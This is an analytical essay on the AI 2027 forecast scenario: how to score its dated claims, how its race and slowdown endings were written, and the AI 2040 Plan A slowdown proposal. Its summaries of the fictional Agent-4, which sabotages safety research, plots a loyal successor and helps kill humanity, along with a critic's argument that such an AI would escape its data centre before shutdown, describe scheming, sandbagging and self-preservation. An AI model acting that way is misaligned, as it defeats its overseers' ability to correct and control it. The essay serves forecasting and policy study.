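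An analyst can therefore cite the supplements to show that several forecasters, using assumptions they wrote down, found 2027 to be among the most likely years for a superhuman coder, but not to show that a calculation gave 2027 as the answer. For the same reason, the bugs in the code don't refute the story, and a superhuman coder in March 2027 wouldn't show that the code was sound.

### How to score a story

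Scoring starts with a list of every claim that has a date and an observable outcome. *AI 2027* contains many. In its story, an AI scores 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025. China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. The American stock market rises 30 per cent in 2026, and late that year 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

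The scorer then separates central claims from incidental ones by deleting each one and checking whether the later events still follow. Removing the protest changes nothing else in the story, but removing the Chinese effort makes the race that pushes OpenBrain to take risks in 2027 much weaker. If AI doesn't speed up AI research, the story has no superintelligence in 2027. If the scorer gave every claim equal weight, a correct guess about advertisements for AI assistants would make up for a wrong one about the Chinese effort.

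Next, before looking at the results, the scorer should write a resolution rule that sets out what evidence will settle a claim and what will count as a hit. OpenBrain, for example, is fictional, so someone has to decide which real company stands in for it. OpenAI's revenue was the obvious comparison in 2025, but by September 2026 Anthropic was earning more than the story's leading company. Other claims have no threshold, such as the claim that AI assistants "struggle to get widespread usage". Claims that were already true at publication should earn no credit.

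The last step is to compare each claim with reality and record the size of the error. For trends, the authors use a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion about two months after that, in June 2025. OpenAI was worth that much in October, about six months after the scenario came out. Dividing two months by six gives a multiplier of roughly a third. A multiplier doesn't work for a yes-or-no event that hasn't begun, such as the Chinese nationalisation, so events need a separate tally.

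The table applies these steps to six claims. The third column is a judgement about the plot that another scorer might make differently.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Due | Does the later plot need it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score is 85% | Mid-2025 | No | 74.5% |
| Leading company is worth $500bn | June 2025 | No | OpenAI was worth this in October 2025 |
| Leading company's revenue is $18bn a year | Late 2025 | Partly, to pay for computing | OpenAI at about $20bn |
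| Rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader | Late 2025 | Partly | About 0–2 months |
| China starts merging its AI research into one collective | Mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it by December 2026 |
| Leading company's revenue is $38bn a year | September 2026 | Partly, to pay for computing | Anthropic at about $65bn |

### The authors' own grades

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project scored its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the measurable claims was roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative claims to be on track.

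The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The authors deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method, and their reason was sensible. But readers would not have to take that choice on trust if the authors had fixed the method in April 2025.

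The time horizon is an even better example of why the scoring rule should be chosen first. The real horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the original model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the scenario's faulty graph. The same data therefore make the forecast either almost perfect or about 50 per cent too fast, depending on which prediction is scored. Readers in April 2025 had only the graph, so the lower score is the fairer one for what the team published.

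The authors scored the qualitative claims fairly strictly. They noted that their description of how companies write rules for a model's behaviour was already true when they wrote it. They had also predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would not recur, and they raised the "MechaHitler" episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok as a possible counterexample. They left the question open because users had prompted some of that behaviour and the chatbot had produced some of it unprompted.

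By mid-2026 the grade had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts reality at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the story's speed. The grade rose partly because the update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a record of accuracy should keep every prediction that has come due.

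The update also reports two clear failures. The story's "China Wakes Up" section has not come true, although its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind looks roughly right. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey the authors chose to measure this showed no increase, and they now wonder whether they picked the wrong one, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but the prediction still counts as a miss under a fixed resolution rule.

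The authors also use the grade to make a forecast. They calculate that if progress continued at 75 per cent of the story's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027. This assumes that the same multiplier applies to the whole story. But the grades so far come mostly from the years of steady trends, and AI could speed up its own development much more or much less than the authors imagined.

### Outside assessments

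Todd compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of actual progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but he takes the 70 to 90 per cent figure from the scenario's own team. He adds the comparison with other forecasters and the revenue figure for September 2026, which *AI 2027* greatly underestimated despite its reputation for predicting fast progress.

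In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) judged on 1 December that the technical forecasts were roughly on track but the one about China was wrong, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo thinks this fits a pattern in which people who took trend lines seriously did well at forecasting AI's capabilities, but trend lines help little with politics, which increasingly shapes what happens.

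Much of the evidence for the pattern comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote alone in August 2021. The team cites it as a track record, with some reason. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted that models would write out their reasoning step by step, that developers would spend more computing power on each answer, and that training runs would cost $100 million. He also put the largest training run of 2024 at around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which Nardo counts as correct. But he was mostly wrong in expecting a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifted people's political opinions, and an internet split into separate ideological systems. In at least one exception to the pattern, he correctly predicted a political decision, the sweeping American export controls on AI chips.

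In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take the 2021 scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Alexander worked on the new scenario, so this is a colleague's opinion. People also still discuss the 2021 scenario because its predictions held up well, while nobody keeps a list of the scenarios that didn't. Its accuracy is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were going, but much weaker evidence about how often such scenarios succeed.

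### How the forecasts moved

After publication, the authors initially moved their forecasts to later dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, and to 2035 in November. He attributed the July change to the corrections to the timelines model and a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

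AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, and the mid-2026 update shortened the forecasts slightly again. Forecasters who only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to announce the previous shift to later dates, so the moves in both directions are modest evidence of good faith.

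However, the old and new medians are not fully comparable. Since mid-2026 the authors have forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Before that, they hadn't settled whether to allow for government delays. Their supplements implied that they did, but some of the authors explicitly assumed there would be none. A scorer needs to know which assumption the authors made, because if a government halts training runs in 2027 and no automated coder appears, a forecast meant to account for delays is wrong, while one that assumes no delays is untested.

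On 22 November 2025 the team added a note to the front of *AI 2027*, explaining that 2027 had been its modal year for AGI and that its medians were later. The note helps with scoring because readers can now score the story separately from the team's beliefs. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2029, the story will be two years off, but that date will be close to what Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

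The team made other changes to the page after publication. In July 2025 it added that updates to the forecast had pushed the median back by a year and a half, and in December it replaced the faulty graph. It dated both changes, which is good practice. Still, anyone scoring the scenario should use a copy saved in April 2025, because the page now has a better graph than the one the first readers saw.

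### Did the wish to persuade make it less accurate?

The authors wanted to be right, and they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer AI. The record can't show whether the second aim made their predictions less accurate. It covers only one team, and the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 amount to far fewer independent tests, because seven are about computing power and because revenue, company value and capability tend to rise together.

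Most of the errors make AI progress look faster than it was, though the revenue forecast was too low. The overstatement could come from a wish to raise an alarm, but it could also come from setting the story in its authors' most likely year when their median estimates were later.

The nearest thing to a comparison group is a survey in which people forecast AI progress for 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81. So people who weren't writing a story were also too optimistic about the benchmark that *AI 2027* got badly wrong, which suggests that storytelling didn't cause that error. But the survey came from AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis of the results by Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, describes the survey as a way to track something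 like the scenario's own worldview. A proper test would need many teams, some advocating a cause and some not, to forecast the same events.

The wish to persuade would also distort the story most in scenes that nobody can score yet. Revenue and test scores are of little use to an advocate. The scenes that might change a reader's mind about policy are the ones where an AI deceives and begins to plan against the company that built it, and these are set in the second half of 2027.

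## Writing contrasting endings such as race and slowdown

A branch point is the moment in a scenario when the story splits into two or more endings. In *AI 2027* it comes in October 2027, a part of the story that nobody can check against real events yet. A committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against the company that built it. The committee's vote leads either to the death of almost everyone on Earth or to people beginning to settle the solar system. The vote might be the most important decision in history, as the contrast between the endings suggests, but two stories can't establish that.

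### The vote and what follows

By October 2027 OpenBrain has handed most of its research to AI. Its newest model, Agent-4, runs as 300,000 copies that think roughly 50 times faster than people. China stole an earlier model in February, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about two months behind.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. It aims to keep doing AI research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. The staff have only indirect evidence of this. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, which suggests it may have been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but such probes are prone to false alarms.

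After a whistleblower leaks a memo about these findings to the New York Times, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Worried researchers ask it to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

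In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, which fail. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of the government and the armed forces, mostly by giving excellent advice. America and China fill special economic zones with robots and weapons until 2029. They then agree to replace their AIs with one that both sides' systems have designed, but the agreement is a bargain between the two countries' misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 the new AI finds that people are in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

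In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, and questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. To help it recover, the president closes the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. By January 2028 the researchers have found a training method that gives the next model, Safer-2, the right goals. A later version makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, which betrays its government. By about 2030 a coup has brought down the Chinese Communist Party, and countries are joining a world government under obvious American control.

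Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, only four months later. In February 2028, the president in the slowdown ending also rejects a compromise with China and decides to outrace it. The name "slowdown" therefore suggests more restraint than the ending contains, and someone who knew only the name might expect years of it.

### Two endings written by different rules

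The authors wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, choosing what seemed most plausible to them at each step. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the same branch point and asked what would most likely lead to humans staying in control. Because they chose that outcome in advance, readers who take both endings as the same kind of forecast will think the slowdown ending more likely than the authors do.

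Lifland told AXRP that the team thought it was valuable to show what success would look like and where it would diverge from failure. They also wanted to appeal to a wider range of readers, and they worried, reasonably, that a single ending would make them seem more confident of catastrophe than they were. A second ending corrects the impression that disaster is certain, but it can easily leave readers thinking that the committee's choice determines the whole outcome.

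The team also tried for a while to write a good ending for a world in which alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals, takes more than two or three months to solve. According to Lifland, they could not make one realistic because it needed geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to believe. This is arguably the most useful thing they learned from the second branch, and it deserved a prominent place in the scenario because policymakers can learn from it that the slowdown ending works only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

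### Is the slowdown ending a recommendation?

The introduction to *AI 2027* states that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a box just before the branch, the authors write that they "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". They do endorse some, and say, for example, that the "slowdown" choice is better than the "race" choice. They also promise policy recommendations that will be quite different from the story. A note at the close of the slowdown ending calls the ending's technical assumptions optimistic and repeats that it is not a plan to aim for.

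Most of this is consistent. A driving instructor can tell a driver whose brakes have failed to steer for the hedge rather than the river, without recommending the hedge as a route. The authors' later proposal also supports their position. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the proposal depends on a joint regulatory regime with China, whereas in the slowdown ending America slows down alone and then tries to win.

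The committee has two options, racing and slowing down, since the only compromise on offer, more monitoring at almost full speed, is a milder form of racing. Telling someone in that position which option is better amounts to advice. The phrase "not a recommendation or exhortation" is therefore accurate about the slowdown ending as a plan, but not about the committee's vote. A reader who concludes that officials should vote to slow down has understood the authors correctly. The introduction could have made this clear by stating that the authors recommend neither ending but would choose slowing down at the branch point.

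The layout of the PDF edition makes the preference easier to miss. It moves the box to an appendix and leaves only its heading, "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", at the branch, so readers in a hurry see only the denial.

### How critics read the contrast

One commenter in an online discussion of AI governance called the scenario an advocacy document. They argued that putting the good ending behind a green button and the bad ending behind a red one strongly pushes readers towards the policies in the good ending, whatever the authors say. They also found the story concrete enough for White House officials to imagine themselves centralising computing power and bringing in outside oversight. The commenter meant this as praise, and wanted more researchers to lead with a compelling story and keep the supporting research on a secondary page.

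The comment is about form and effect, and it leaves intent open. Its point about form is hard to dispute, because most readers will understand what red and green signify. It is less clear which policy the story promotes. Government officials join the committee before the vote, so both endings include official oversight. The slowdown ending adds the outside researchers, the transfer of computing power, the readable model and the shutdown of Agent-4. Because these changes come together, readers can't tell from the story which of them mattered. A supporter of racing could fairly ask why OpenBrain doesn't also get the extra computing power and the outside researchers in the race ending.

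A critic writing as SE Gyges saw almost the opposite message. *se gyges response to ai 2027* argues that the story is pro-OpenAI and overwhelmingly pro-American, and that making an arms race with a Chinese company the main plot conveys that it matters greatly who builds superintelligence first. The slowdown ending partly supports this reading, because America slows down, still wins and ends up dominating the world. The race ending counts against it, since America stays ahead and its people die along with everyone else. Two attentive readers found very different policies in the same story, which is a good reason for authors to state their preferences outright.

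Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, considered only the race ending realistic. Writing for himself in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he said the slowdown ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles". He did not object to hopeful stories, and had written one himself, but he thought that authors need to label them as exercises in hope.

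Harms expects that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, noticed that a committee might shut it down, and escaped from its data centre as a precaution. *AI 2027* argues in a footnote that escaping would probably do the AI more harm than good, because someone would eventually notice, but it admits that this could be wrong. This argument is much stronger before the committee's vote than after it. While OpenBrain trusts Agent-4, waiting quietly is a good strategy. Once the committee has turned against it, Agent-4 has far less to lose by escaping, yet in the slowdown ending it mostly keeps to its assigned tasks until OpenBrain turns it off.

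His other objections are about how people would behave. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, because leaders used to managing humans would ask for better supervision rather than a different kind of mind. He expects that if one country rolled back its models, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere. He also doubts that the 2028 US election would pass without AI splitting the country along party lines.

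The authors concede much of this. Lifland agreed on AXRP that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should. He said all the authors would at least accept that the people in it could not be very confident of success, since the race was still on and they had gained very little time. So they disagree with Harms mostly about how much luck the ending needs and how clearly they labelled it. The note at the end of it mentions luck, but readers reach the note only after the happy outcome.

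Harms nevertheless calls slowing down urgent. The two views are consistent because a policy can be worth pursuing even if a particular story of its success is unlikely. Suppose the slowdown ending needs five independent lucky breaks, each with an 80 per cent chance. All five would happen only about a third of the time, but a slowdown might succeed in other ways, and racing may be even worse.

### What two endings imply about a policy

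The effect of slowing down is the difference that it makes to the chance of a good outcome:

P(good outcome | slowdown) − P(good outcome | race)

The vertical bar means "given", so both terms are conditional forecasts. The first is the probability that things go well if the committee slows down, and the second is the probability that they go well if it races. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 45 and 25 per cent. Slowing down then raises the probability of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, which would be an excellent reason to do it. But one good ending and one bad ending suggest that slowing down always works and racing always fails, a difference of 100 points.

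| Choice | Humans stay in control | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 45%, told as the slowdown ending | 55%, untold |
| Race | 25%, untold | 75%, told as the race ending |

With these numbers, the most likely result of either choice is that humans lose control. If both endings had followed the rule used for the race, both might well have been disasters, and under the rule used for the slowdown, both would have been successes. Either pair would have made the choice look less important than it is, whereas the published pair probably makes it look more important. Applying one rule to both branches doesn't solve this, because a difference of 20 points has to be stated in numbers and no pair of stories can convey it.

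The formula does not include the probability that the committee chooses to slow down. AI 2027 presents the race ending as the more plausible one, which combines a view about how the committee would vote with a view about what would follow, and a reader can't infer the second view from the first. Someone might think that officials will almost certainly race and that racing is only slightly more dangerous, or that they will probably slow down and that racing would be fatal.

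### What the committee doesn't know

The endings also exaggerate the effect because readers learn before the vote that Agent-4 really is working against OpenBrain, while the committee has only a few odd test results. A real committee would have to consider that the alarm might be false, in which case racing would be much less dangerous.

The next table splits the invented figures accordingly, assuming the committee would be right to put the chance of a false alarm at 40 per cent. Each percentage in the first two rows is the chance that humans stay in control.

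| Choice | Alarm is real (60%) | Alarm is false (40%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 35% | 60% | 45% |
| Race | 5% | 55% | 25% |
| Effect of slowing down | 30 points | 5 points | 20 points |

The overall figure for racing is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 55 = 25 per cent, and almost all of it comes from cases in which the alarm is false. Because the story includes only cases with a real alarm, the effect rises from 20 points to 30 before either ending begins. Lifland and his coauthors may think a false alarm is much less likely than this, and Lifland considers disaster overdetermined once misaligned AIs are running everything and everyone defers to them. But an official who must act on ambiguous evidence needs to see the case in which the worried researchers are wrong.

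Another piece of luck comes before the vote, when Agent-4 is caught scheming. In a footnote, *AI 2027* calls it very plausible that nobody would catch it. Without the warning signs there would be no memo, no leak and probably no vote. Both endings share this luck, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it does mean that the choice might never arise. A government that planned to slow down once it saw clear signs of danger would be relying on signs that may well never appear.

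### The two missing endings

If the committee had a 30 per cent chance of voting to slow down, the figures in the first table would give these odds for the four kinds of ending:

- The committee races and humans lose control: 52.5 per cent.
- The committee races and humans stay in control: 17.5 per cent.
- The committee slows down and humans lose control: 16.5 per cent.
- The committee slows down and humans stay in control: 13.5 per cent.

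On these assumptions, the omitted endings account for about a third of the total probability, and the hopeful ending that the authors included is the least likely of the four. Different assumptions would change the order, but readers cannot tell which order the authors believe in.

An ending in which the slowdown fails would show which parts of the plan matter most. The new training method might teach Safer-2 to look aligned without being aligned, and nobody would find out in time because AIs wrote most of the later safety tests. China might go to war over America's growing advantage in computing power, as it considers doing in the story. Or some members of the committee could use the AIs to seize power. Each failure calls for a different precaution, and an official who has read only the successful version has little reason to take any of them.

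An ending in which the race goes well would present the best case for racing. It would also help supporters of racing see what they have to believe, such as that OpenBrain could repair Agent-4 without slowing down much. In such an ending, the alarm might be false, the quick fixes might work, or the race might stop later. In the existing race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 for a treaty to pause AI development, the American public mostly favours talks, and the president refuses because America is winning. A version in which he accepts would change only one more decision.

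The authors have invited such work. They wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and asked both companies to sketch their own versions in about ten pages. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) branches off from the slowdown ending when OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. This branch helps show that the original two endings were only a sample of the possible outcomes, though readers who finished the scenario in 2025 may never come across it.

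### Making the contrast fairer

The most valuable addition would be a sentence at the branch point giving both conditional probabilities: "If the committee slows down, we think humans have a 45 per cent chance of staying in control; if it races, 25 per cent." Lifland said the authors' exact probabilities for the slowdown ending differ, so they could give a range or a pair of figures for each author. A reader who put the figures at 10 and 5 per cent would then know that they disagreed with the authors about the danger, even if they agreed about the committee's vote.

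AI 2027 would first have to define a good outcome. In the slowdown ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials takes control of the AIs, and the story leaves open whether they ever give it up. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so by their description neither ending is clearly good. A reader who counts permanent rule by a small group as a failure will give the slowdown a lower chance of a good outcome than a reader who asks only whether humans remain in charge.

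Holding luck constant is harder. Writers can first list the events after the branch point that don't depend on the choice, and give them the same result in both endings. AI 2027 does this with China's AI, which is misaligned in both. For events that do depend on the choice, writers can note the odds beside each one, so that readers see when an ending requires several favourable results.

Lifland pointed out that a writer who always picks the most likely next step produces a world with too few surprises. Such a writer will always leave out an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, although it has a 60 per cent chance of happening at least once in 30 months. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have drawn more such events at random. A writer who does this in a branching scenario should put the same outside events into both endings where possible. For example,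 a war over Taiwan that interrupts the slowdown should at least threaten the race.

Writing all four endings in full would take a lot of work, and few people would read them. A paragraph on each missing ending would be enough to explain how likely the authors think it is and what would cause it. The team already had material for this from its tabletop exercises. In his MIRI essay, Harms encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how those games ended. Counting how often the players slowed down, and what happened when they did, would show whether slowdowns in the games often failed. It would not give real probabilities, because the organisers chose the participants and wrote the rules.

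Authors should also disclose which ending they revised more and what they wanted the revisions to achieve. The introduction to *AI 2027* says that the hopeful branch went through several iterations, but so did the main story, and readers can't tell which ending received more work. The aim of the revisions matters more than their number, because rewriting a race to make each step more believable could move its ending in any direction, while rewriting a slowdown until humans keep control can only move it toward that outcome. The more skilfully writers do this, the harder it is to tell that the ending took repeated attempts.

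## Writing a scenario to recommend a policy

Rewriting a story until it ends well can be a good way to look for a plan, though it is a poor way to forecast. A recommendation scenario such as *AI 2040: Plan A* does this openly. Anyone writing such a scenario still has to work out how to get from the present to the good outcome, and check that those steps would work in reality.

### Working backwards and working forwards

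Backcasting starts from a target and works back to the present, one precondition at a time. The International Energy Agency's roadmap to net zero, for example, starts from an energy system with no net emissions in 2050 and works back to milestones such as an end to sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035. The AI Futures Project cites this roadmap as a precedent for its own planning.

Suppose the target is that by 2040 people hand power only to AIs they have good reason to trust. Researchers would first need years to study AIs that are very capable but still controllable. Rival countries would have to pause AI development at that level to give them the time, and none would do so without a way to check on the others. So someone has to build the checking equipment first, and a government could start funding that now.

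The chain shows what the target requires, but a writer can complete it without considering whether China would want to sign or what a company would do in the last month before the pause.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post from AI Futures Project, proposes testing a policy by working forwards. The writer puts the policy into a plausible future and repeatedly asks what happens next. At each step the writer also checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a company in the story could gain by cheating but doesn't, the writer has to change the story or explain why it doesn't cheat. This method tests and strengthens a single plan, whereas scenario planning, as in the British and Brussels sets, explores a range of futures.

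Writing forwards and working backwards go well together. In an early version of the group's own scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. Writing forwards led the group to realise that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist. The group then worked backwards, adding a crash programme to develop the technology, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. It also changed its current policy priorities.

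### What writing a plan out exposes

The missing technology is an inconsistency, one of six weaknesses that the AI Futures Project says its test can expose. Some proposals turn out to have very little content. A person who calls for the "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may discover, when they try to write the first scene, that they don't know who would decide what.

Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. The case for retraining, for example, is often based on the fact that displaced workers found new kinds of jobs after earlier waves of automation. But if AI does all office work and soon learns to run robots, a writer who follows workers displaced by AI for a few years may find that there aren't enough jobs left for them.

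A popular goal can also have consequences that nobody has thought through. The post quotes the essayist Gwern on what America would do after beating China to AGI by a year. The goal of winning the race doesn't specify whether America would then hack Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

Optimistic assumptions are harder to notice, especially when someone in the story ignores their own incentives for no stated reason. Countries that sign an AI treaty because they fear losing a race, for instance, will probably keep looking for ways around it. The group recommends challenging a draft with questions such as "What if the CEO secretly wants to be a dictator?"

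Finally, a policy may miss the main problem. The post's example is strict liability for AI developers in the world of *AI 2027*. When OpenBrain has to choose between an AI it can't trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival, a liability law makes little difference. The group accepts that supporters of liability may be more worried about misuse, or may see the law as one part of a larger package. For such modest policies, it suggests finding a story in which the policy changes the outcome, then asking how much the writer had to change their default picture to produce that story. This is probably the post's most useful advice for everyday policy work, because most proposals are modest.

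One reader objected that the equilibrium question assumes rational governments, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls as counterexamples. The post already partly addresses this by allowing actors to behave against their interests if the writer explains why. The writer has to apply this rule to welcome surprises too, and explain why a president would give up a lead for the common good as fully as why one would start a trade war over an insult.

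### What the method costs

The AI Futures Project concedes that readers can't tell from a story how sure its authors are. No novelist would write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", so confident and tentative predictions read the same. Readers also can't tell which details are essential to the plot, and may spend the whole debate on one that the authors could have cut. Supplements and footnotes help only the readers who open them.

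Stories also take a long time to read. The PDF of *AI 2040: Plan A* is 90 pages long, as Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?*, and the team added a one-page summary for policymakers two months after publication.

Working out a plan in detail can also make someone more confident in it while they are still confused about a part they skipped. Outside reviewers can catch some of this confusion. The group thinks the biggest risk may be fixation on one path, partly because people find an event more likely once they have pictured it in detail. It recommends favouring policies that would work in many futures and writing several scenarios. This is good advice but time-consuming to follow, since *Plan A* took up most of the team's time for a year.

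### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040: Plan A* came out on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy organisation, started the project and had the final say on its content.

The default course and the recommended one begin with the same two years. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and in 2028 AI dominates the presidential election. If the next president lets the race continue, AI automates coding in early 2030 and research accelerates until superintelligence arrives about a year later. In the recommended course, America offers China a deal in 2029, China accepts, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040.

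Hamamoto describes the deal's first year as deliberately crude but easy to verify. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold. Each country sends inspectors to the other, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of its AI computing power. All new training runs stop, but companies can keep running existing models. Each side fits the other's data centres with devices that detect training.

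Research resumes in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo set out in the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox:

- Buy time by keeping AI research at a more normal pace.
- Make almost all AI research public, while keeping customers' conversations private.
- Spread AI widely, so that many companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
- Keep progress reversible, so that a collapse of the deal returns everyone to roughly where they started.

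To make progress reversible, the authors borrow an idea from nuclear deterrence, which they call "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, America and Canada would try to seize the Chinese centres, but China would destroy them first. America would likewise destroy its centres in Mongolia before they could be seized.

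In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the countries pause again and use the time to learn how to make AI trustworthy. In 2040, they cautiously resume developing AI toward superintelligence.

Axios summarized the proposal as "slow everything down", which is fair about superintelligence but misleading about daily life. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year for part of the 2030s, and most Americans lose their jobs and live on a government dividend.

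### Which parts are forecasts

The authors call the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though they treat the effects of adopting the recommended policies as predictions. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the story is deliberately a bit optimistic about government and assumes that officials do what the authors advise. Critics can therefore challenge its forecasts by arguing that smugglers would hide ten times as many chips as the authors expect, but not by arguing that no president would offer such a deal.

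China's acceptance is harder to classify. It could be part of the recommendation, in which case the authors have assumed one of the most difficult steps, or a forecast of how China would respond to the American offer, which needs a probability. It reads more like a forecast, because the story gives Beijing reasons to agree, including fear of what America might do if it reached superintelligence first.

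Some details are there for realism, and are neither what the authors want nor a simple result of the policy. In the scenario, every American adult receives $45,000 from the dividend in 2032, while people in other countries receive an average of $1,200. According to Hamamoto, the authors don't consider this gap fair and call it a concession to political reality. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan as the team wrote it, objected that readers can't easily tell which parts are aims and which are there for realism. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates them. A label beside the relevant passage would work better, because a reader who already takes the dividend for a proposal has no reason to check a supplement.

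The dates cause a similar problem. The default year of 2030 comes from Larsen's median, and the authors chose it partly because they had already told a story set in 2027. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, and his median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. By his estimate, a deal struck in 2029 would more likely than not come too late to prevent it. The authors want governments to act soon and don't recommend waiting until 2029, but a policymaker could easily mistake the scenario's dates for a recommended schedule.

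### How likely the authors think it is

In the July 2026 interview, the figures were 5 to 20 per cent for something like Plan A happening and roughly 15 per cent for catastrophe if it does. The chance that it happens and avoids catastrophe is the first figure multiplied by 0.85:

- Low end: 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25 per cent.
- High end: 0.20 × 0.85 = 17 per cent.

The result, about 4 to 17 per cent, is rough because it combines a range from several authors with one author's estimate of the danger.

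The scenario's own supplement, Lifland's *Comparing Possible Plans*, gives different numbers. Hamamoto checked it in October 2026. The table's two outcome columns give Lifland's medians if America attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely the plan is to happen.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
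|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown deal with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | America sabotages China's projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation, no sabotage | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at almost full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Halt to frontier development for at least a few years | Not given | Not given | Counted under "other" |

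In the supplement, individual authors estimate a 70 to 81 per cent chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A. Multiplying these estimates by 3 to 15 per cent gives a joint chance of about 2 to 12 per cent, noticeably lower than the interview figures imply. Even the most optimistic author's estimate leaves a 19 per cent risk of takeover, higher than Kokotajlo's 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

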